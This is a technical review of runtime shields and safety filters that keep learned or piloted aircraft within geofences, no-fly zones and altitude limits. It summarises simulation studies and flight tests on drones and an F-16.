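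The parcel drone's decision points could be waypoints. If they are 150 metres apart and the drone flies at 15 metres per second, the shield has ten seconds for each computation. But a zone announced just after the drone passes a waypoint may lie across the leg it is already flying, and the shield then has to restart the computation with less time.

*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) tested the approach on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, not on drones or airspace limits. Before the learner's snake enters a corridor, the shield computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision if it does, and it updates these values when the opposing snake chooses a corridor. Computing a complete shield for the game in advance took about six hours on a notebook computer. A computation of that size could not be repeated in time for an airspace restriction that takes effect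 within minutes, but a limited look-ahead may be feasible.

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) makes a post-shield easier to update. Its shield stores a strategy template, a compact description of infinitely many winning strategies. Templates are easy to combine when a rule is added, and computing one has the same worst-case complexity as computing a single strategy. In the demonstration, a user adds walls while a simulated robot moves on a grid, and the software recomputes the shield during the run. Adding a wall is much like declaring a no-fly zone, although the test involved no drone. A template does not help a drone four moves from the exit, because no winning strategy exists there.

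The method also enforces goals that the agent must eventually reach. This helps when the airspace changes, because a shield that enforced only safety would let the parcel drone hover in front of the new zone until its battery ran low. An adjustable parameter sets how strongly the shield pushes the agent towards these goals. Anand and colleagues suggest raising it, for example, when a robot urgently needs to recharge.

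### Repairing the specification

A change during flight can also contradict the designer's assumptions about the environment. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that then rewrites the specification and computes a new shield from it.

GR(1) (generalized reactivity of rank 1) is a fragment of linear temporal logic. A GR(1) specification has the form "if the assumptions about the environment hold, the system keeps its guarantees". Each side can contain starting conditions, rules relating each step to the next, and goals that must be met again and again. Synthesis takes polynomial time, compared with doubly exponential time for the full logic. However, the game has a state for every setting of the Boolean variables, so each added variable can double the number of states.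 The countdown rule fits this form if the designer adds three Boolean variables to store the automaton's state.

During operation, a checker watches for events that contradict an assumption. When it finds one, the software pauses the agent, and a learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. A synthesis program then tests whether the system can still keep all its guarantees. If so, the new shield is ready. Otherwise, the synthesis program produces a strategy by which the environment could force a violation, and the learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification always has a shield and that its winning region contains the current state.

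The tests of the method covered two simulated tasks, neither of which involved a drone or an airspace limit. In the first, a controller must run a mine's pump when the water is high and switch it off when there is methane. The designer assumed that high water and methane never occur together. When they did in the test, the repair made the pumping rule apply only when there was no methane. The agent with the adaptive shield then satisfied the repaired specification in every test run. An agent whose fixed shield enforced both original rules had complied throughout training but failed every test run.

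The second task was the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine picks up divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. In the test, the oxygen began to fall twice as fast once it reached a certain level. The fixed shield failed every time, while the adaptive shield always kept the submarine from running out. The adaptive agent's average reward was 58.8, compared with 75.6 for an agent whose shield already contained the repaired rules. The standard errors were 20.4 and 13.9, so the difference may be due to chance.

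Georgescu and colleagues consider GR(1) fast enough for real-time adaptation, but they report no repair times and warn that the repair loop can become a bottleneck when specifications are large or repairs are frequent. Delays matter more for a drone than for a simulated submarine in a game, which can wait for the repair to finish, because a drone hovering inside a closed zone uses up the time it has to leave.

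### A repaired rule can be weaker than the law

Georgescu and colleagues prove that a repair never makes a specification's guarantees stricter, since any behaviour that satisfied the old guarantees also satisfies the new ones. So a repair cannot add a new no-fly zone. The designer has to include a general rule such as "obey every active zone" from the start, and the repair deals only with assumptions that turn out to be false.

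A designer might assume that no zone takes effect while the drone is more than three moves from its edge. The fire zone breaks this assumption because it takes effect when the exit is four moves away. A repair would drop the assumption and, since the drone can't leave within the three-move deadline, might extend the deadline to four. The shield would then have a permitted action again, but the drone would break the authority's rule even though it complied with the repaired one. The mine experiment also measured success against the repaired guarantees.

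Georgescu and colleagues answer that the repair weakens guarantees only when necessary, as little as possible, and in a form that people can read. Their repair procedure builds on *Adapting specifications for reactive controllers*, in which Buckworth, Alrajeh and colleagues accept that adaptation often means giving up some functionality, ideally gracefully. These restrictions on the repair are a good answer to the worry that software might change rules arbitrarily or in secret, and a readable record would help an operator report the breach, but neither makes the fourth move legal.

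Repair is still defensible as a fallback, because a drone four moves inside restricted airspace will break the rule whatever it does and needs instructions for getting out. An operator would want the software to give up the delivery before relaxing an airspace limit. The Seaquest repair set similar priorities, giving up some diver rescues to preserve the oxygen rule. But the mine repair relaxed a rule that protects against flooding, so operators can't assume that a repair will put safety rules first.

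*Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, 2023) addresses conflicts between the requirements of independently developed functions. Earlier methods give one function priority and disable the rest. Chu's method temporarily weakens one or more requirements so that all the functions can continue in part, and the paper demonstrates this in case studies on autonomous drones. If one function keeps the drone out of a closed zone and another keeps it away from other aircraft, such a compromise could put the drone slightly inside the zone, so for a legal limit it is better to decide beforehand which function takes priority.

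### Keeping the deadline and measuring the delay

Another option is to leave the rule as it is and limit how late the drone can be. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, do this for tasks with time windows. They use signal temporal logic, which describes real-valued quantities over time and can express "visit a charger within every 90 steps". Their checker is a safety filter without an automaton. For a single target that does not move, it tracks

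*b* = *τ* − *D* / (*u* − *d*),

where *τ* is the time remaining, *D* the distance to the target, *u* the agent's top speed and *d* the disturbance bound. As long as *b* is not negative, the agent can still arrive in time. At each step, the filter computes the smallest correction to the policy's command that keeps the task on schedule. For moving targets, it also allows for the furthest they could travel.

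The formula also applies to leaving a zone. If the parcel drone is 120 metres from the edge with 12 seconds left, a top speed of 15 metres per second and a disturbance bound of 3, then *b* = 12 − 120/(15 − 3) = 2, so the drone has two seconds to spare. At 180 metres, *b* is −3, and the drone cannot be sure of leaving on time. Yüksel and colleagues start training episodes only from states in which the task is feasible, so they do not solve the case of a drone too deep in a new zone to leave in time.

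In simulation, an agent using the filter had to keep visiting one of two moving chargers while it learned another task. It met the requirement in 99.56% of cases. With a moving charger and two randomly moving targets, each with its own deadline, the rate was 95.2%. The failures were mainly late arrivals, which occur when the agent's top speed is too low to stay on schedule. The filter then relaxes its constraint as little as possible, and a theorem bounds the delay in terms of that relaxation. Arriving late at a charger may do little harm, but leaving a closed zone late is a violation, so a failure rate of nearly one in twenty would be more serious for airspace limits.

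"Dynamic" in the paper's title refers to moving targets. The rules stayed fixed during each episode, and the paper mentions drones only as a possible use. The simulated agent could also change its velocity instantly, which a drone cannot. Suppose the parcel drone is flying deeper into the zone at full speed when the 12 seconds begin. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, it takes 5 seconds and 37.5 metres to stop, which leaves it 157.5 metres from the edge. Flying out at 12 metres per second takes another 13 seconds, even if the drone regains its speed at once. It therefore leaves the zone six seconds late, rather than two seconds early as the formula predicted.

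## Experiments in simulation

Simulation lets researchers repeat a flight thousands of times and breach an airspace limit without harming anyone, but the results hold only for the physics in the simulator. The simplest simulators model almost no physics, and the drone jumps from one waypoint or grid cell to the next. More detailed ones include thrust, tilt, wind or the delay before a drone responds to a command.

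### A mission planner on a map of waypoints

*Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) computes automaton shields for a surveillance drone that flies between 15 waypoints. A human operator, not a learned policy, gives orders such as "monitor this location". Planning software turns the orders into waypoints, and the shield checks each waypoint before it reaches the autopilot. The paper mentions reinforcement learning only as future work, although Alshiekh and colleagues had published their shield for it in 2017, so the work is probably older than its 2019 date suggests.

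The mission has six rules:

- The drone may fly only between waypoints that the map connects directly.
- It may not stay at a waypoint with unreliable radio contact.
- It must leave a restricted operating zone within two steps.
- It may not visit locations on a possible adversary's path more than once in any three steps.
- When a ground sensor reports a target, it must visit a matching waypoint within seven steps.
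- When its battery is low, it must return to the landing site within ten steps.

The restricted-zone rule has the same form as the previous section's deadline for leaving a newly closed zone. It is weaker than the parcel drone's helipad rule because it lets the drone enter. Each rule becomes a safety automaton, and the product of the automata is the shield's specification.

Humphrey and colleagues trace one correction step by step. The drone is at waypoint 3, and the operator orders it to watch waypoint 12, inside the restricted zone. The planner sends waypoints 11 and 12, and the shield lets both through. The planner then sends 12 again to keep the drone there, which would break the two-step limit, so the shield sends the drone to waypoint 15 instead. The planner keeps planning as if the drone were at 12. When the operator next asks for waypoint 13, the planner sends 13, but the map has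 no connection from 15 to 13, so the shield has to route the drone through 14. If the operator keeps changing the order, the drone can lag behind the planner's assumed position forever.

An older design, the *k*-stabilizing shield, guarantees that its corrections end within *k* steps of an error, whatever the planner does next. No such shield exists for this mission, because some sequences of planner commands could prolong the mismatch indefinitely. The admissible shield always enforces the rules but gives a weaker guarantee of recovery. It ends the corrections in the fewest possible steps where it can guarantee an end, and elsewhere it chooses the correction that would end soonest if the planner's next commands allowed it. For example, if the drone is at 14 and the operator lets the planned position stay at 13, the drone catches up.

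A learned policy that reads the drone's true position at every step would avoid most of this trouble, but one that commits to several waypoints at once, such as OpenFlyV2's policy with its twelve, could fall behind in the same way.

Computing a shield that allows for planner errors takes a lot of computing time. After an error, the shield has to consider every state the planner might be assuming, so the program tracks sets of automaton states instead of single states. The number of possible sets doubles with each added state, and in the worst case the computing time does too. Humphrey and colleagues measured the actual times on a computer with a 2.6 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory.

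| Waypoints | Rules | Automaton states | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Connections | 9 | 0.52 s |
| 15 | Connections | 16 | 12 s |
| 15 | Connections, radio, restricted zone, adversary | 23 | 28 s |
| 15 | Connections, radio, restricted zone, one sensor | 100 | 307 s |
| 15 | Connections, battery | 115 | 690 s |
| 31 | Connections | 32 | 122 s |
| 31 | Connections, radio, restricted zone, adversary | 38 | 238 s |

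Adding the restricted zone to the connection and radio rules on the 15-waypoint map raises the number of states from 16 to 19 and the time from 14 seconds to 19. The increase is small because the automaton has to count steps only at waypoints inside the zone, whereas the battery countdown can run at any waypoint. No run in the paper combines all six rules.

With a cooperative planner, the shields for the 15-waypoint map can end their corrections in five to seven steps. Humphrey and colleagues report no breach rates or completion rates from simulated missions, so the case shows that a program can compute such a shield but gives little evidence of how well the drone would do its job. The model also omits altitude, wind and position error, and it assumes that every leg takes one step whatever its length and that the drone always reaches its next waypoint. No rule covers the three tall buildings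 on the map, so the drone presumably avoids them because the map omits connections that would cross them. The parcel drone could avoid the helipad in the same way, if the autopilot stays close to the line between waypoints.

### Masks for no-fly zones and batteries

In 2023, *Learning to Recharge* built no-fly zones into the training of the policy itself. The simulated drone must bring every target cell into its camera's view in as few steps as possible, landing to recharge along the way. The maps range from 32 by 32 to 50 by 50 cells.

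The study also tests a valid mask, which removes only actions that make no sense, such as flying east while on the ground or landing outside a landing zone. It is weaker than the immediate mask, which checks only the next cell, and the invariant mask, which also checks the battery.

To apply the battery test, the software first computes a distance *D* for every cell:

- *D* = 1 in a landing zone
- *D* = ∞ in a no-fly zone
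- *D* = 1 + the smallest *D* among the four neighbouring cells, everywhere else

Landing zones have the value 1 because landing uses one unit of charge. If the drone has *b* units before a move, the invariant mask allows the move only if *D* in the new cell is at most *b* − 1.

The following small map, invented for illustration, has a landing zone in 1A and a no-fly zone in 2A and 2B.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
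|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **B** | 2 | ∞ | 6 | 7 |
| **A** | 1 | ∞ | 7 | 8 |

A drone in 3B with 7 units of charge needs 6 to get home, 5 for the detour through row C and 1 to land. The valid mask allows all four directions. The immediate mask removes "west", which leads into the no-fly zone. The invariant mask also removes "south" and "east", because the drone would have 6 units left in a cell from which it needs 7 to get home, so it must fly north. With 8 units, it could also fly south or east.

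The published formula, taken literally, also applies this test to landing, so it would forbid a drone with one unit left from landing in a landing zone. The software presumably makes an exception, but the error is typical of what can go wrong when a designer writes a mask by hand instead of computing it from a game.

In this simulation, the shield can enforce the no-fly zones by checking only the next cell, because the drone has no momentum and can always return to the cell it came from. Only the battery requires looking further ahead. Every move has exactly one outcome, so a shortest-path calculation replaces the game against the wind.

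To measure the effect of each mask, the study trained three agents per mask on the same three maps, for 120 million steps each.

| Mask | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Two agents never took off, and the third flew out and did not return |
| Valid | 10–20% of training episodes ended in a violation, and no agent finished a mission |
| Immediate | Agents finished about 90–95% of missions by the end of training and crashed in the rest |
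| Invariant | No violations, and agents learned to finish missions early in training |

The immediate mask makes it impossible to enter a no-fly zone, so the remaining 5–10% of failures must come from empty batteries. The improvement from the immediate to the invariant mask therefore comes from looking ahead to prevent empty batteries, rather than to avoid no-fly zones.

The study also showed the weakness of penalties described earlier. Agents lost 5 points for a violation and 0.02 for each step, so they lost fewer points by crashing than by flying more than 250 further steps without covering anything, and missions on these maps could last 1,200 to 1,500 steps. As training gave more weight to distant rewards, crashing became the best strategy for agents that lacked the invariant mask and had not yet learned the task. The comparison in the table avoids this by discounting each later step by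 1%, which caps the total penalty for all future steps at 2 points.

A masked agent can still fail to complete its mission. An agent that kept no record of where it had been and always chose its highest-scoring action got stuck in about 4.5% of missions on its training maps, for example by endlessly taking off, landing and recharging. Agents that kept such a record and chose their actions with some randomness finished only 27.5% of missions on an unfamiliar map divided by a long barrier. The mask still applies on a new map, because the software recomputes the distances from that map, but the policy's skill may not carry over.

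The checker uses a table of distances instead of an automaton, and its guarantee holds only if "east" always moves the drone exactly one cell east. The model has one cruising altitude, no speed and no wind. A gust could push a real drone sideways into a cell that the mask forbids, and a headwind would make the trip home use more charge than *D* predicts.

### A power loop under a three-metre ceiling

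A real drone accelerates, tilts and may overshoot as it moves between two grid cells. Potok's *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) was an early attempt to include this motion. A learned planner directed a simulated fire-fighting quadcopter with nine state variables. The shield used reachability analysis, which computes all the states a drone could pass through during a manoeuvre, and rejected actions that might lead to a collision. Because the modelled drone moves the same way everywhere, the software could reuse a computed region by shifting it to the drone's new position. The test involved obstacles rather than airspace limits, and the shield did not use a safety automaton.

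Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, tested an altitude limit on a simulated quadrotor. It had to fly a power loop, a vertical circle combined with a full flip, under a hard ceiling of 3 metres. The loop has a radius of 1.5 metres and is centred 2 metres above the ground, so a quadrotor that follows it perfectly reaches 3.5 metres, half a metre above the limit.

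The policy commands thrust, up to four times the drone's weight, and rotation rates. At this level of control, height and speed alone do not determine whether a state is safe. An upright drone climbing at 4.5 metres per second rises another 1.03 metres after it cuts its thrust, because only gravity slows it down. If the drone is upside down, full thrust also pushes it towards the ground, and it stops climbing within 0.21 metres. (Both figures ignore air resistance.)

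Yun and colleagues use a safety filter based on a backup policy:

1. They certify a small set of states near steady hover, called the base set, in which a simple controller can keep the drone indefinitely.
2. They train the backup policy to reach the base set quickly without crossing the ceiling. Arriving safely after *N* steps earns a score of β<sup>N</sup>, with β between 0 and 1, and crossing the ceiling first earns nothing.
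3. During flight, the filter repeatedly simulates what would happen if the backup policy took over for the next *T* seconds.
4. The filter then chooses the command closest to the task policy's own that keeps a safe takeover possible.

The filter measures the safety of a state *x* as

*h*(*x*) = min { min<sub>0≤t≤T</sub> (3 − *z*<sub>b</sub>(*t*)), *h*<sub>B</sub>(*x*<sub>b</sub>(*T*)) },

where *z*<sub>b</sub>(*t*) is the drone's height during the simulated takeover, *x*<sub>b</sub>(*T*) is its final state, and *h*<sub>B</sub> is non-negative inside the base set. If *h*(*x*) is at least zero, the backup policy can bring the drone to hover without crossing the ceiling. The filter limits how fast each of these margins may shrink, and the limit tightens as the margin gets smaller.

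The states with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 serve the same purpose as a winning region, but the filter never has to list them. It only simulates from the current state, which makes a model with ten state variables manageable. The learned backup policy needs no separate proof. A poor backup policy can recover the drone from fewer states, which makes the filter more cautious but not less safe.

Yun and colleagues compared the method with seven alternatives. They trained each method ten times and tested every resulting policy in 1,000 episodes. The position error in the table is the root-mean-square distance from the reference path, averaged over the middle half of the results. Part of the reference path is illegal, so a compliant drone cannot reduce this error to zero.

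| Method | Episodes without a breach | Worst breach | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 47.3% | 0.62 m | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 99.9% | 0.004 m | 1.14 m |
| Constrained training (SAC-Lagrangian) | 58.6% | 1.79 m | 1.94 m |
| Constrained training (CPO) | 70.0% | 2.41 m | 10.62 m |
| Barrier filter (CBF-RL) | 100% | none | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 100% | none | 1.99 m |
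| Backup filter, hand-designed backup | 100% | none | 1.34 m |
| Backup filter, learned backup | 100% | none | 0.59 m |

The policy trained with the high penalty breached the limits in about one episode in a thousand, and never by more than four millimetres. In this task, the filters prevented only slightly more breaches than a well-chosen penalty. But an operator cannot know beforehand whether a penalty is high enough, and the penalised policy strayed about twice as far from the path as the policy with the learned backup.

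Tracking differed widely among the methods that never breached the ceiling. The barrier filter could use only thrust to respect the limit, so it could not benefit from rotating the drone. The hand-designed backup policy could rescue the drone from 60% of task-relevant states, and the learned one from 84%. Near the ceiling, the figures were 35.5% and 69.3%. A better backup policy lets the drone fly closer to the limit before the filter has to intervene.

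Yun and colleagues also tested adding the filter only after training, which matters to operators who want to put one behind a finished policy. The drone still complied in every episode, but its tracking was 41–45% worse than that of a policy trained with the filter in place. When they removed the filter from a policy that had trained with it, every episode had at least one breach. Such a policy has learned to rely on the filter and should never fly without it.

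Another experiment kept the ceiling and added two vertical walls, one on each side of the loop's centre and 1 metre from it. The permitted space was 2 metres wide, while the loop measures 3 metres across. The drone stayed within all three limits in all 10,000 episodes, with a position error of 0.74 metres. Computing a command took 0.82 milliseconds, compared with 0.62 milliseconds with the ceiling alone.

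This is the closest the experiment comes to the parcel drone's corridor, but the added limits also required a new base set and retraining. The backup policy took 43 minutes to train on one graphics processor, and the task policy took more than 14 hours. The guarantee doesn't depend on training the task policy, which only improves tracking. But retraining the backup policy would still take far too long when a fire zone takes effect in mid-flight.

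The method has no automaton and enforces only fixed limits on position, so it could not express a rule such as "leave within three steps". Its proof assumes that the drone starts in a state from which the backup policy can rescue it, and that the equations of motion are known and deterministic. The simulation meets both conditions and also provides perfect knowledge of the drone's position. For future work, Yun and colleagues list uncertain dynamics, limits that the drone must perceive with sensors, and hardware tests.

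### A parachute at the edge of a geofence

*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reversed the usual arrangement by pairing a conventional autopilot with a learned safety switch. In simulation, the autopilot flew a hexarotor, a drone with six rotors, along a path inside a box-shaped geofence, and the switch decided when to take control away from the autopilot. The recovery action was to turn off the rotors and open a parachute, so every false alarm ended the mission.

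The simulator has more than 250 variables, but the switch uses only a few: the distance to the geofence in each direction, the drone's velocity, the horizontal wind and whether the parachute is already open. It computes one score for continuing and one for deploying the parachute, each a weighted sum of these variables with learned weights, and picks the option with the higher score. The designers chose weighted sums over a neural network because they are easier to inspect and verify.

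For a single edge, the result might resemble the rule "deploy when the distance to the edge falls below 5 + 2*v* + *w* metres", where *v* is the drone's speed towards the edge, *w* is the wind speed in that direction, and the coefficients are invented for illustration. In still air, a drone flying parallel to the edge could come as close as 5 metres without triggering the parachute. A drone approaching at 5 metres per second with a tailwind of the same speed would trigger it at 20 metres. The baseline switch would deploy the parachute at the same fixed distance for both drones.

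Training such a switch is difficult because deployment is irreversible and reinforcement learning normally involves occasional random actions. Flights in this simulator last hundreds or thousands of steps. If the switch chooses randomly between its two actions on 1% of steps, it opens the parachute by accident in over 99% of 1,000-step flights. In the first attempts, the switch deployed the parachute in every episode. The final version started from weights estimated from flights with the fixed-distance switch.

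Each episode had a random wind field, strong enough that the autopilot left the geofence on about a quarter of flights when it had no switch. The study varied the settings of the learned switch and the fixed-distance rule, and plotted how often the drone stayed inside the geofence against how often the parachute opened. The learned switch did better throughout, but the results appear only as a curve, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

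The learned switch has no automaton or winning region and offers no guarantee. Its training objective is a weighted sum of penalties, with 1 point for leaving the geofence and α for deploying the parachute. If the chance of leaving is *p*, the average penalty for continuing is *p*, so a perfectly trained switch would deploy only when *p* is greater than α (ignoring discounting and failed recoveries). α therefore acts as a risk threshold, much like ε in a probabilistic shield. However, the switch estimates the risk from experience instead of calculating it from a model as a probabilistic shield does, and its estimate may be wrong.

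The recovery is also the least realistic part of the simulation. The parachute's drag acts only vertically, so the model omits the wind's sideways push on the canopy. A real descent from 60 metres at 5 metres per second takes 12 seconds, and a wind of 5 metres per second could carry the drone 60 metres, the full width of the parcel drone's corridor. The switch also receives the wind as an input, whereas a real drone has to estimate it.

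### A deterministic shield for a learned safety layer

*Aero-VPA* (2026) trained a policy to imitate an expert planner and fly a simulated quadrotor through forests. In the original design's safety layer, five small networks predicted how the scene would change, and the drone slowed down or braked when their predictions disagreed. A separate speed limit, computed from the depth camera, was meant to let the drone stop within the free space ahead.

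Testing exposed several gaps in this layer. Disagreement between networks is only a rough sign of danger, because it can stay low in unfamiliar surroundings. The camera covers 73 degrees horizontally, and the speed limit depends only on the current image. The policy sent the drone in a direction with no valid depth reading in 26.2% to 36.4% of its decisions, depending on the version, compared with 3.7% for the expert.

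The proof behind the speed limit also did not apply, because it assumed a reaction time of at most 0.53 seconds. The simulated drone did not respond for 0.24 seconds after a command, and then approached the commanded velocity with a lag of another 0.5 seconds. At 5 metres per second, the drone travels one metre further for each additional 0.2 seconds of delay.

The policy was also weak. Its first version failed all 60 test missions, although its commands on recorded expert flights were typically within 0.02 metres per second of the expert's. It had learned to repeat its last command. When the researchers replaced the last command in its input with one from a different moment, the output changed by 0.85 metres per second, but replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by only 0.01. Further training with corrections from the expert raised the success rate to between 11.1% and 21.1%,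 depending on the version.

The added shield contains no learned parts. It remembers obstacle points from the depth camera for 15 seconds, including points that have left the field of view. For each of the 24 remembered points nearest to the drone's predicted position 0.4 seconds ahead, it limits the speed towards that point to

min { 1.5*h*, √(6*h*) } metres per second,

where *h* is the distance in metres beyond a safety radius of 0.55 metres. With *h* = 1 the drone may approach at 1.5 metres per second, and with *h* = 0.2 at 0.3. The shield removes only the excess speed towards the obstacle, so the drone can still slide past it. It also limits horizontal speed to 0.7 metres per second in directions the camera cannot see, unless the drone is retracing its own path, and makes the drone climb if it sinks below 0.8 metres.

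If the drone comes within 0.45 metres of a remembered point, the shield takes over completely and flies it back along its own path for up to a metre. It then turns the drone towards the next waypoint and gives it a short push. Without the push, a policy that repeats its last command might leave the drone hovering forever after the shield stops it.

The evaluation flew the same 180 missions with and without the shield. For the most successful version of the policy, the results were:

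| Outcome | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 21.1% | 52.2% |
| Crash | 72.2% | 22.2% |
| Timeout | 2.8% | 23.3% |

All six versions of the policy improved by 30.0 to 34.4 percentage points. The researchers had used some of the missions to revise the shield, but the success rate was almost the same, at 52.1%, on the 144 missions they had not used. The improvement is clearly real, though much of the reduction in crashes was offset by more timeouts. The drone also flew slowly, at average speeds of 1.16 to 1.36 metres per second.

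In a pilot test of an early version of the shield, 10 of the 11 crashes happened while the shield was flying the drone. Most of these were collisions with obstacles beside or behind the camera. A backup manoeuvre therefore needs the same checks as the policy it replaces. The early version also slowed the drone whenever the predictor networks disagreed, which held it at 1 metre per second for an average of 18 seconds per mission and led to timeouts. The final version switches this feature off.

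The shield in *Aero-VPA* has a small automaton with modes for flying, backing off, nudging and holding still. The designer wrote these modes by hand to organise the recovery, rather than computing them from a safety specification. The paper proves that the speed limit keeps the drone away from a single fixed point if the drone follows its commands exactly, but states that the full shield has no guarantee. The simulated drone responds too slowly to meet the proof's condition, and obeying the limit for one point can violate it for another. The forests contained no moving obstacles, and the software ran on a cloud graphics processor instead of the small onboard computer it is intended for.

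None of the missions included a geofence or a ceiling. The closest thing to an airspace limit was the minimum height of 0.8 metres. A version for the parcel drone could take its points from a stored map of the helipad's circle, which would remove the problems caused by a narrow camera view and a short memory. The delayed response would remain, and errors in the drone's estimated position would matter more, because the camera could not detect that the drone was closer to the circle than its estimated position indicated.

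## Flight tests of enforced fences and ceilings

A real aircraft responds late to commands and estimates its position from sensors, so a flight test includes both problems even if the designer did not model them. In flights against real geofences, researchers have tested a safety filter on an F-16, a similar filter on a racing drone, and a NASA monitor called Safeguard. All three flew with human pilots or conventional autopilots, and none is a shield computed from a safety automaton.

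### How the F-16 filter works

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes 14 test scenarios, which the team flew in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. The aircraft was the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing autonomous flight software. A filter called Guardrails prevented a pilot from rolling the jet into a geofence. It repeatedly computes whether the jet could still escape with a level 180-degree turn, rather than looking up safe actions in a table.

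The filter's model describes the jet with eight numbers: roll, pitch, heading, north and east position, altitude, roll rate and load factor. Load factor is the force the pilot feels, in multiples of *g*. The filter can change two commands, roll rate and load factor.

Each limit has a function *h* that is positive while the jet is legal:

- Floor: *h* = *H* − *H*<sub>min</sub>
- Ceiling: *h* = *H*<sub>max</sub> − *H*
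- Geofence: *h* = **n** · (**p** − **p**<sub>g</sub>)

*H* is the altitude, **p** is the jet's horizontal position, **p**<sub>g</sub> is a point on the fence, and **n** is a unit vector pointing from the fence into the permitted airspace. The third formula gives the distance to the fence, which the software converted into a time to collision. When several limits apply, *h* is the smallest of their values.

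A positive *h* is not enough, because a jet can be inside the fence and still have no room to turn. The radius of a level turn is *V*²/(*g* tan *φ*), where *V* is the speed and *φ* the bank angle. For example, at 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres, so a jet flying straight at a fence one kilometre away would cross it while turning.

Guardrails therefore measures the escape instead of the present position:

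1. It simulates the backup turn from the jet's present state for the next *T* seconds.
2. It finds the smallest value of *h* along the simulated path.
3. It checks whether the jet has completed the turn by the end.
4. It blends the pilot's command with the backup command, giving the backup more weight as the result of steps 2 and 3 approaches zero.

Step 3 also gives a number, which is non-negative once the turn is complete. The smaller of the two numbers is *h*<sub>I</sub>, and the safe set consists of all states with *h*<sub>I</sub> ≥ 0. The filter behind the simulated 3-metre ceiling used the same kind of measure, but it then solved for the permitted command closest to the policy's own. That requires the gradient of *h*<sub>I</sub>, which is expensive to compute for an aircraft model. Blending avoids it:

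command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command, with *λ* = e<sup>−β max(0, *h*<sub>I</sub>)</sup>.

The constant β determines how early the backup takes effect. Suppose *h*<sub>I</sub> is in seconds and β is 0.5. With ten seconds in hand, *λ* is below 0.01 and the pilot notices nothing. With two seconds in hand it is 0.37, and at zero it is 1. If the pilot demands a roll of 60 degrees per second towards the fence and the backup demands 20 degrees per second away from it, the two cancel at *λ* = 0.75, which corresponds to *h*<sub>I</sub> of about 0.6 seconds. (These figures are invented.)

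The jet cannot leave the safe set without first reaching *h*<sub>I</sub> = 0, where the backup has full control and, by the definition of the set, keeps the jet inside. This safety proof requires an accurate model and a backup that ends in a condition the jet can hold indefinitely, such as flying directly away from one straight fence. In a closed keep-in area, the jet would eventually reach the far side, so the backup would have to end differently, perhaps in a circle.

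### A pilot told to break the limits

For the altitude test, the team set a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet. The pilot started just below 21,000 feet, tried to climb through the ceiling and then dive through the floor. The jet stayed between the limits, and *λ* never reached 1, so the pilot always had some control. When the pilot turned away from a limit, *λ* fell quickly and the filter stopped interfering.

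After testing the geofence alone, the team combined it with an altitude floor. The pilot flew level towards the fence, climbed to just under 22,000 feet at about 50 seconds, and then lowered the nose to about five degrees down to reach both limits at roughly the same time. Guardrails began to intervene at about 100 seconds. It banked the jet to about 60 degrees, away from the fence, and commanded between 1 and 3 *g* to raise the nose before the jet reached the floor. The pilot ended the test by taking over at about 140 seconds. The jet broke neither limit. Its closest approach is shown on a curve but not given as a number.

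Enforcing a fence and a floor together is a harder test than enforcing either alone because turning and holding altitude both use the wing's lift. Banking more steeply to turn away from the fence directs more of that lift sideways and leaves less to keep the jet above the floor, unless the load factor rises.

The final tests added a load-factor limit of 4 *g*. In one, the filter banked the jet to 75 degrees and turned it parallel to the fence while the pilot tried for about 30 seconds to bank towards it. A level turn at 75 degrees needs 3.9 *g*, which left the filter almost no margin. The pilot then flew away, regained control, and turned hard back towards the fence with the nose down. The filter stopped this attempt at about 180 seconds. When the pilot pulled up hard at the floor, the filter allowed the climb but capped the commanded load factor at 4 *g*. In another test, the pilot repeatedly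 tried to break the limits for ten minutes but never got through the fence or the floor.

The load factor exceeded its limit by fractions of a *g*. Guardrails clamped the command, but the jet overshot it because the real controls are more complicated than the simple lag in the model. The excess did not affect the airspace limits, but it shows that a system that satisfies a limit in the model can still exceed it in flight.

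*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports success on all 14 test points. If these were independent trials with the same chance of failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 19% at 95% confidence. The evidence is stronger than that because some scenarios included several attempts to breach a limit, but others tested only the load factor. The tests show that the method works on a full-size jet, but not how often it would fail in service.

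The team also reports several limitations. While the pilot pushed against the floor, the jet bobbed up and down as control shifted between pilot and backup. A steeper blend would reduce this, but the team chose not to use one because it would leave the pilot less control. The filter began to act relatively far from the floor, which wastes airspace. In some tests the jet lost speed rapidly, which the model does not predict because it has no equation for airspeed. The model also omits wind.

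### A racing drone at 104 km/h

The method came from smaller aircraft. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) put a similar filter on a quadrotor that a pilot flew using video goggles. The geofence was a box, and the backup manoeuvre was to brake to a stop. If the drone was close to a wall, the backup also moved it away, since it could otherwise get stuck there.

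Because a blend that suits a fast drone is wrong for a slow one, Singletary and colleagues divided *h*<sub>I</sub> by the drone's speed towards the boundary before calculating the blend. For the same value of *h*<sub>I</sub>, the backup gets more weight in a fast approach than in a slow one, and a drone flying exactly parallel to the boundary stays fully under the pilot's control.

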